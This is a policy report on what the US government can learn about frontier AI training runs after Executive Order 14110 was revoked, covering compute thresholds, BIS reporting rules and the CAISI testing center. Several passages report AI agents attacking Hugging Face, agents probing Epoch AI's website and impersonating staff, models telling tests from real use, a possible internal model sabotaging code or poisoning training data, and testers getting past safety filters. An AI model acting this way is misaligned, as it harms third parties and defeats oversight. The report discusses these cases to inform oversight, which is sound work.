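# What the US government can know about frontier AI training runs after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

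## Training runs and what a government might want to know about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies make these models through training runs. A training run is a computation that lasts weeks or months and produces the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their largest runs. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and by December 2026 no general federal reporting requirement had replaced it.

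Federal officials have since had to learn about models in training by other routes: tests that companies agree to, a classified assessment of cyber capability, contracts, incident reports, filings with state governments, and the chips, electricity and money that a run uses. The visibility these routes give, meaning what officials know about a model in training or can find out in time to act, depends partly on how companies build the models.

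### How a company makes a frontier model

Developers first collect text, code, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. During the next stage, pre-training, an algorithm feeds the examples to the model, compares its predictions with the actual data and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

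In post-training, staff fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the algorithm rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or working code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to larger models. A government that watched only pre-training would therefore miss a stage at which dangerous skills can appear. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment because of security fears, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

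Throughout a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point in training. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, use or copy to another building, and it can also be stolen. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, is usually done on a finished or nearly finished checkpoint. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to that checkpoint.

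Companies use their own models internally before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The public gets the model later, through an app or a paid interface. Some developers instead publish the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

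### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Four quantities give the figure:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × utilization × seconds of running

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, running at 40 percent for 90 days:

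100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This cluster would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the main reporting threshold of the 2023 order, on the 29th day. The first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to exceed that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, within weeks of the revocation. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Three of the four terms in the formula have been growing. By Epoch AI's median estimates, chip speed grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and the length of runs by 1.5.

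Training compute can also be calculated from a model's design. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data (times the number of passes over the data, if there is more than one). This method works before the run begins, but it needs design details that companies guard closely, whereas an outsider can sometimes guess which chips were used and for how many days. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a margin of a factor of 3 either way, and its speculative ones, including its estimate for GPT-4, a factor of about 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ could therefore mean anything from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. The developer, which pays for the chips, has far more accurate figures.

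### Six questions

A government that wanted to follow a model from plan to release would ask:

1. Is a run planned or under way?
2. How large is it, and where does it take place?
3. How well does the developer protect the weights?
4. What can successive checkpoints do?
5. How does the company use the model internally before release?
6. What has gone wrong during training or testing?

Officials cannot ask to test a model they have never heard of, so they first need to know that a training run exists. This information is most useful before training begins. If officials learn of a run only after it has ended, they can still request tests, but they can no longer set conditions on the training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later, companies might also have to submit a structured argument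 that a run is safe, and eventually obtain approval, as they would for a rocket launch.

The size of a training run gives a rough forecast of the model's capability and lets officials identify which companies deserve their attention. Its location determines which state's law applies, which utility supplies the power and whether the developer uses the machines through a cloud company. These facts change slowly because someone has to build the site first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading clusters of more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars, and projects that the largest in 2030 will need two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power. Information about size and location is useful from the construction of the data center until the end of the run.

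Weight security has a harder deadline because theft can't be undone. The thief gets the product of the whole run for almost nothing and can strip out its safeguards. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. If so, he points out, it has fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. Either way, officials need to know about security before the first capable checkpoint exists, which may be long before release.

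Tests of successive checkpoints show when a model acquires a skill, which can happen quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that evaluations from "the past few days" had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not released. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra did meet its Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). An official who learns this during training can ask for tighter security or a pause, but one who learns it from a test of the final checkpoint can at most ask for limits on release, with a launch date already near. A good test result is also less reassuring than it once was because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*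 notes, models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Charnock and colleagues are chiefly concerned with models that do AI research. If such a model were compromised, or pursued aims its makers did not intend, it could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or poison its successor's training data. They would have companies disclose how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. This information is useful from the first day of internal use, and loses much of its value once the model has helped to build the next one. Rules that take effect only at release do not cover this earlier use. Companies' own procedures can also leave gaps. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the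 company has deployed externally, but internal ones only "in some cases".

Accidents reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. In October 2026, agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Victims need to learn of such incidents within hours or days, while they can still fix the vulnerability. The information remains useful for months to other developers with similar test set-ups.

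### Notice, access and results

Officials can have notice of a training run, access to the model, or a report of test results, and having one does not give them the others. With notice, they know the run exists. With access, government testers can put their own questions to a checkpoint, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. With a report, officials learn what the company's own tests found.

Someone notified of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run starting in March does not yet know what the model will be able to do. Testers with access to one checkpoint can measure its capabilities, but they cannot tell how many other checkpoints exist, who has copies or what the company's engineers are doing with them. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,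 2026), which is an example of notice.

Companies usually decide what to report about their results and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, gave one developer 50 percent for sharing its results. That developer "aims" to inform the authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The developer makes that judgment itself and chooses what to tell them, so officials who receive no report cannot tell whether the model is safe or the developer has set a high threshold for reporting.

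Some in Congress want to close these gaps by embedding government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would have them test models before internal as well as external deployment. These evaluators would almost certainly notice a new training run.

### Should the government know?

The case for federal visibility starts with the fact that a cyberattack or an escaped agent harms people outside the company, while the company holds the information that could warn them. Agencies also need that information before a model's release so they have time to patch their own systems or prepare a response. Outsiders catch mistakes as well. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their safety filters to testers from the British government and from the Commerce Department's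 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Delay may also make oversight harder. Nat Purser, whose institute favors mandatory audits, argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are more difficult to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

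Companies first object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the objection has merit. Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, concede that details of how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new pre-training run well before release. Public news that a competitor had shifted chips to internal research could even speed up the race. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors through secure channels. This would keep the details from rivals but put them in government files. Any foreign intelligence service would want a file that records where the runs take place, how companies guard the weights and which safeguards fail, so the proposal depends on the agency's own security.

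The burden on companies depends on what the government asks for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that companies already plan and check a frontier run at length, so sharing the risk assessment would add little work. This argument is convincing for notifying the government of a run, because a company starts few such runs and knows the numbers in advance. It is less convincing for repeated tests of checkpoints, which take skilled staff and a lot of computing. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and note that developers already report such scores when they release a model.

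The objection about political misuse has the least satisfactory answer. An administration that knows what each company is training, and when it hopes to release it, could delay a critic's model, favor a friend's, or pressure a developer to change how its model discusses politics. Anthropic's draft federal bill contains one kind of protection. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could move to block a model, only for a few catastrophic risks, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington; no other federal agency could suspend one. This limits the government's power to stop a model but does much less to prevent officials from quietly using information, which requires no court order. Yet withholding information from officials also carries a political risk, since Charnock and colleagues list misuse of powerful internal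 systems by company insiders among the dangers of secrecy.

### January 2025 to December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), and in September California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and in August the government finalized a voluntary framework for early access to certain models. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, and on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December, Hashim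 and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the Force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

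## Mandatory reports under Executive Order 14110 and how they ended

Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the Commerce Department of their largest training runs and report their test results. It did not give government testers access to the models. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months. In that time, Commerce conducted one publicly known survey and proposed, but never finalized, a rule requiring regular reports.

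### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

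These companies had to report on:

- training: any current or planned work on such a model, including the physical and digital protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- weights: who owns and holds them, and how the company protects them;
- red-team results: how the model performed when testers deliberately tried to draw out dangerous or faulty behavior, and what the company did about it.

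The order's requirement to report red-team results relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, had not yet written. Until NIST issued the guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This section of the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no results on that risk to report.

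The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. (A separate provision dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.)

Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to define the reporting thresholds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep them up to date. Until it did, interim thresholds applied. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, presumably lower because these models are much smaller than chatbots and more directly relevant to pathogens. A cluster had to be reported if it was in a single data center, had internal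 networking of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example is exactly at that last threshold. A company with 50,000 chips would not have had to report its cluster, but a training run on it at the same 40 percent utilization would pass 10²⁶ operations on the 58th day. Some training runs would therefore have been large enough to report even though the clusters they ran on were too small.

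The interim wording also left a loophole. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report planned training, but the threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company planning its first run of that size could have argued that it did not yet have a covered model.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, before Commerce had written a rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2024). BIS surveys industries that matter to national defense using powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial capacity.

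On the same day, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said at Stanford that the survey would require companies to report "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. As she described it, the requirement was much broader than the order's, since most language models are trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. She did not say when it would take effect or what the government might do with the answers, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that the requests would go out soon, with a deadline of 30 days. Raimondo told him she would see a refusal to answer as "a red flag". His account puts the survey slightly later than the Federal Register does, but BIS, which sent the survey, is the more reliable source for the date.

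Three days after that date, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the task as complete. It said agencies had used the DPA "to compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. Companies had 30 days to reply, so few if any can have done so by then. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) infers that the claim referred to the survey, in which case the White House was announcing that Commerce had sent the questions. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) kept a tracker of the order and counted a task as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet. They rated this one "in progress", noted that Commerce had not said which companies had to comply,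 and by 31 May 2024 had found no further conclusive evidence.

Better evidence came in September, when BIS stated in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey, and explained how it would treat companies that had already submitted complete answers. In October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) went further, stating that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) repeats that sentence almost word for word, so it adds no independent confirmation.

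It is therefore reasonably certain that several companies answered, and that their answers covered training plans, test results and clusters. Neither statement mentions the ownership or protection of weights, which the order also required companies to report, but perhaps only because press releases are brief. Commerce named no respondents and did not say how many companies it had surveyed or heard from. In September, BIS published a figure of "between zero and 15" companies, but this estimated how many exceeded the reporting thresholds at that time, not how many had responded. The lower bound of zero is odd because BIS had held survey answers for months. Either the answers had not established whether any company exceeded the thresholds, or BIS chose a wide range to protect its respondents.

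The models covered by those red-team results are also unknown. BIS thought the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and Grok-3, the first model estimated to have passed it, was released after the revocation. The results companies sent in 2024 therefore probably covered smaller models or ones still in development. Much of Grok-3's training must have taken place while the order was in force, but it is unclear from the official statements whether xAI told Commerce about it.

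### The rule proposed in September 2024

A survey gives a picture of one moment. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the earlier exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release for the proposed rule, which would have turned it into a permanent system. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, with a month for comments. It changed several of the order's interim terms:

| | Order, interim terms | Proposed rule |
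|---|---|---|
| General models | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned within six months |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
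| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

BIS closed the loophole in the interim wording by counting runs instead of finished models. The new cluster definition brought in machines spread over several buildings but left out systems whose networks were too slow. So that companies would all calculate in the same way, the rule excluded sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero and can double the peak speed a manufacturer advertises, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

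The definition of training was also broad. It covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including reinforcement learning from human feedback. This would have captured post-training, but the text left unclear whether a company should add together the operations used in each stage. If pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10²⁵, the total would be above the threshold, but the company could argue that it had conducted two runs, each below it.

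The reporting requirement applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report to BIS.

Notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and had to list the runs and clusters planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions about the subjects listed in the order and anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. The company had 30 calendar days to answer, 14 more to complete an incomplete reply, and seven to answer any clarifying question, and it could ask for an extension. A company that had filed once and had nothing further to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters.

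A company that decides in March to start a training run on 1 September would notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sends its questions that day, the company would answer by 15 May. If the first answers are incomplete and the next are unclear, and officials take a week over each reply, BIS would have a full file by about 19 June. It would then have ten weeks to raise security concerns before training begins.

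The schedule works much less well for a run planned at short notice. If a company decided on a 90-day run and started it on 16 April, the run would end on 14 July, one day before the next notification was due. Detailed answers would follow in mid-August at the earliest, long after the run had produced the first checkpoints a thief might want. Few companies could arrange a very large pre-training run that quickly, because they need to secure the chips first. Companies could more easily start another round of reinforcement learning at short notice on a cluster they already have.

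### Objections to the rule

BIS estimated that the new survey would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks' work by one person every quarter. Split among only five, it is 1,000 hours each. Either figure is small for firms that run clusters costing billions of dollars, and BIS noted that all the companies affected were "well-resourced".

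The reporting burden could have fallen on more companies as they reached 10²⁶ operations. BIS anticipated this and said that the Secretary would update the thresholds, which might limit the number of new respondents. Raising the thresholds would have kept the burden low, but each increase would also have exempted some runs from reporting, and a run that is ordinary for the leading companies can still produce a dangerous model.

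Keeping the information secret was harder. BIS described it as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The DPA forbids officials to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. That rule does not protect the files against theft, and the proposed process began with a quarterly notification sent by email.

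The order also drew a legal objection at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing soon after Biden signed it, when one speaker described its basis in the DPA as "extraordinary emergency powers". BIS answered in the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cyber defenses were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure.

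SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, acknowledged that BIS had a critical role in safeguarding national security and that its expertise in export controls was an important reason for giving it the task of collecting reports. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* proposed broader quarterly reports, a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen behavior, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips. These proposals address weaknesses in self-reporting.

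### How far officials could rely on the reports

The system's main strength was that companies had to answer. Under the rule, a company above the threshold would have broken the law by staying silent or by falsely confirming that it had nothing to report. BIS could also have compared every American developer's plans, submitted on the same dates and in answer to similar questions. No company can see its competitors' plans this way. BIS would often have received the notice before training began.

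But the companies themselves counted the operations, described their security and summarized their tests. The DPA lets the government inspect records and premises, but the proposed rule set out no routine for inspections and gave officials no access to checkpoints or training logs. If a developer had misjudged its model's abilities in good faith, its report to BIS would have contained the same error.

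The cluster reports offered a partial check on the training reports. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If its owner reported a single training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about five-sixths of that capacity must have gone to something else or stood idle. Officials would have had good reason to ask how it was used. It might have gone to customers' queries, small experiments or an undeclared run, and BIS would again have depended on the company to say which. Chaudhry's chip registry would make the cluster reports more reliable by helping to find unreported clusters, but it would not do the same for the training reports because it would not show what the chips were doing.

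Test results were weaker evidence than notice of a run. Like the order, the proposed rule called for the results of red-team tests without requiring any particular test. A company that searched hard for dangerous behavior would have had more of it to report than one that barely looked, and a careless reader might have thought the second company's model was safer. Standard tests would have reduced this problem, which is why the order tied the reports to NIST's guidance, but someone outside the company would still have needed to repeat a few of the tests to check the results. Chaudhry's confidential channel would also help, since employees often know which tests their company skipped.

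Quarterly reports are also slow compared with how quickly a model's abilities can change. Had the rule been in force in August 2026, OpenAI would not have had to report its concerns about Astra's cyber capabilities until 15 October, six weeks after confirming them, unless it was answering questions about its July notification at the time. OpenAI told the administration voluntarily and sooner than the rule would have required, but voluntary notice is not a better system, because the next company may keep quiet. The case supports Chaudhry's one-week deadline, although BIS would have to define "unforeseen" tightly enough that companies neither reported every bug nor avoided reporting by deciding that they had foreseen everything.

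### The revocation

If BIS had finalized the rule by the new year, the first notifications would have been due on 15 January 2025. On 20 January, the day he took office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that this order rescinded Executive Order 14110. The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports "on an ongoing basis".

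Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required White House advisers and agency heads to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The revocation had already removed the basis for future reports, and the new order extended to work that agencies had already begun, including the proposed rule.

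BIS had not finished that rule. AGORA, a catalog of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on text collected in mid-November. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the rule, but this makes little practical difference, because a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final version, and this one cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its legal authority. The revocation did not change the DPA, so BIS could still survey an industry, but it no longer had a presidential order to survey this one. Trump returned to the oversight of advanced models in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those of the 2023 order, but described its oversight of models as voluntary.

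It is also unclear whether Commerce kept the 2024 survey answers. Revoking an order does not erase the files collected under it, and federal records law generally prevents officials from destroying files at will. The answers should also still be confidential, because the DPA protects them, not the order. If Commerce kept them, it has a record of what several companies were planning, testing and building in early 2024, before any known model had passed 10²⁶ operations. Some of this may still be useful, such as the locations of clusters. The training plans were out of date within a year or so, and after January 2025 the order no longer required companies to update them.

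## The federal testing center: mandate, staff and independence

After the revocation, most of the government's direct contact with developers went through a small office within NIST that had never been able to demand anything from them. The Biden administration had set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its aims were to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium on responsible development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* recounts. The institute lost much less than BIS did on 20 January 2025 because its access had not depended on the reporting requirement.

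### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised innovators relief from such standards. The complaint hardly applied to the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate.

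CAISI kept the functions that matter most for the government's knowledge of frontier AI. It remained industry's main point of contact in the government and would continue to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same".

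The emphasis did change. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The 2023 order had also named models that evade human control, a danger that is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The new task list covered foreign systems at some length, including the search for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in adversaries' models. It also gave CAISI the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: the spread of AI through the American economy, its adoption overseas, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities presumably comes under secure deployment.

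In late September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 October CAISI had accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. For now, the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. In November 2026 the office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, listed the same six tasks as the Commerce Department had in 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

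None of the six tasks is to find out which companies are training what. CAISI's staff learn of a training run if a developer mentions it, for example while arranging a test.

### The AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of what the Trump administration wanted from CAISI is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. Its recommendations on frontier models included:

- evaluation: CAISI should work with developers to assess the national security risks of their models, such as new kinds of cyberattack or help with weapons of mass destruction;
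- Chinese models: CAISI should study how far they censor answers and repeat Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate";
- foreign projects: several agencies should monitor frontier AI work abroad that may affect national security;
- incidents: CAISI should help to bring AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, should update its playbooks;
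- recruitment: NIST and other agencies should give priority to hiring leading AI researchers.

The plan does not require a developer to report a training run, a cluster or a test result, and it sets no compute threshold. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations, so it could not have imposed such requirements itself. CAISI evaluates American models in partnership with their developers, so the developers decide whether and when it evaluates a model.

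The plan treats foreign developers very differently. IAPS, a think tank, welcomed its recommendation that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects". Under the plan, American agencies should try to find out about a large training run in Shanghai, but a company conducting one in Texas can choose whether to tell them. This is consistent with the administration's policy of removing burdens from American developers. CAISI's contacts with companies may fill part of the gap, since a company that wants a model tested has to say when it will be ready. Officials then learn about a launch date, which is much less than the training plans BIS collected in 2024.

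Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on evaluating frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies implemented it. They have carried out parts of it. CAISI has continued to test American models. It has also assessed Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and has agreed with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems that agencies are considering buying, according to NIST. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST presented them as progress on the plan's incident recommendation, ExecutiveGov reported. Whatever agencies have learned about foreign projects is not public. Their record on recruitment is poor, partly because of money.

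### Budget, staff and directors

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates for chip speed, number of chips and length of run, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown about thirteenfold between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. CAISI does not need thirteen times the money to test a model trained with thirteen times the compute, but testing has become more laborious as models have turned into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to look at every step it took.

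The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it counts an extra $5 million a year that CAISI gets from a two-year federal loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. On those figures, the British institute has nearly twice as much to spend per employee, which affects both salaries and the computing power available for tests.

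Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. CAISI does have some very strong people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But a few good testers on a budget of $15 million a year will struggle to follow successive checkpoints at several companies at once, even if every company cooperates.

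The center's directors have changed much faster than its budget. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, became director the same month and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

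CAISI depends on developers' willingness to hand over unreleased models, and they are more likely to do so if they know who is in charge and expect that person to stay. An ordinary regulator can manage for a while without a permanent head because companies have to deal with it. Burns's removal also gave AI researchers a reason to hesitate before joining, because most people with experience of testing frontier models got it at one of a few companies, any of which might fall out with the White House.

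### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The report also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally.

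The Journal's sources described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to carry more weight. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued that CAISI should keep its power. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow releases, whoever ran it. White House officials had already made CAISI take down an announcement in May that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

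The halt appears to have been complete for American models, but it did not cover everything. On 17 July NIST published its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. The assessment was still the latest on CAISI's page in late November.

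There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since attackers can also use findings about failed safeguards. This would justify withholding technical details, or waiting to publish until a developer has fixed a flaw. The argument applies less clearly to findings about Chinese propaganda. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained to Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had recommended publishing on that subject.

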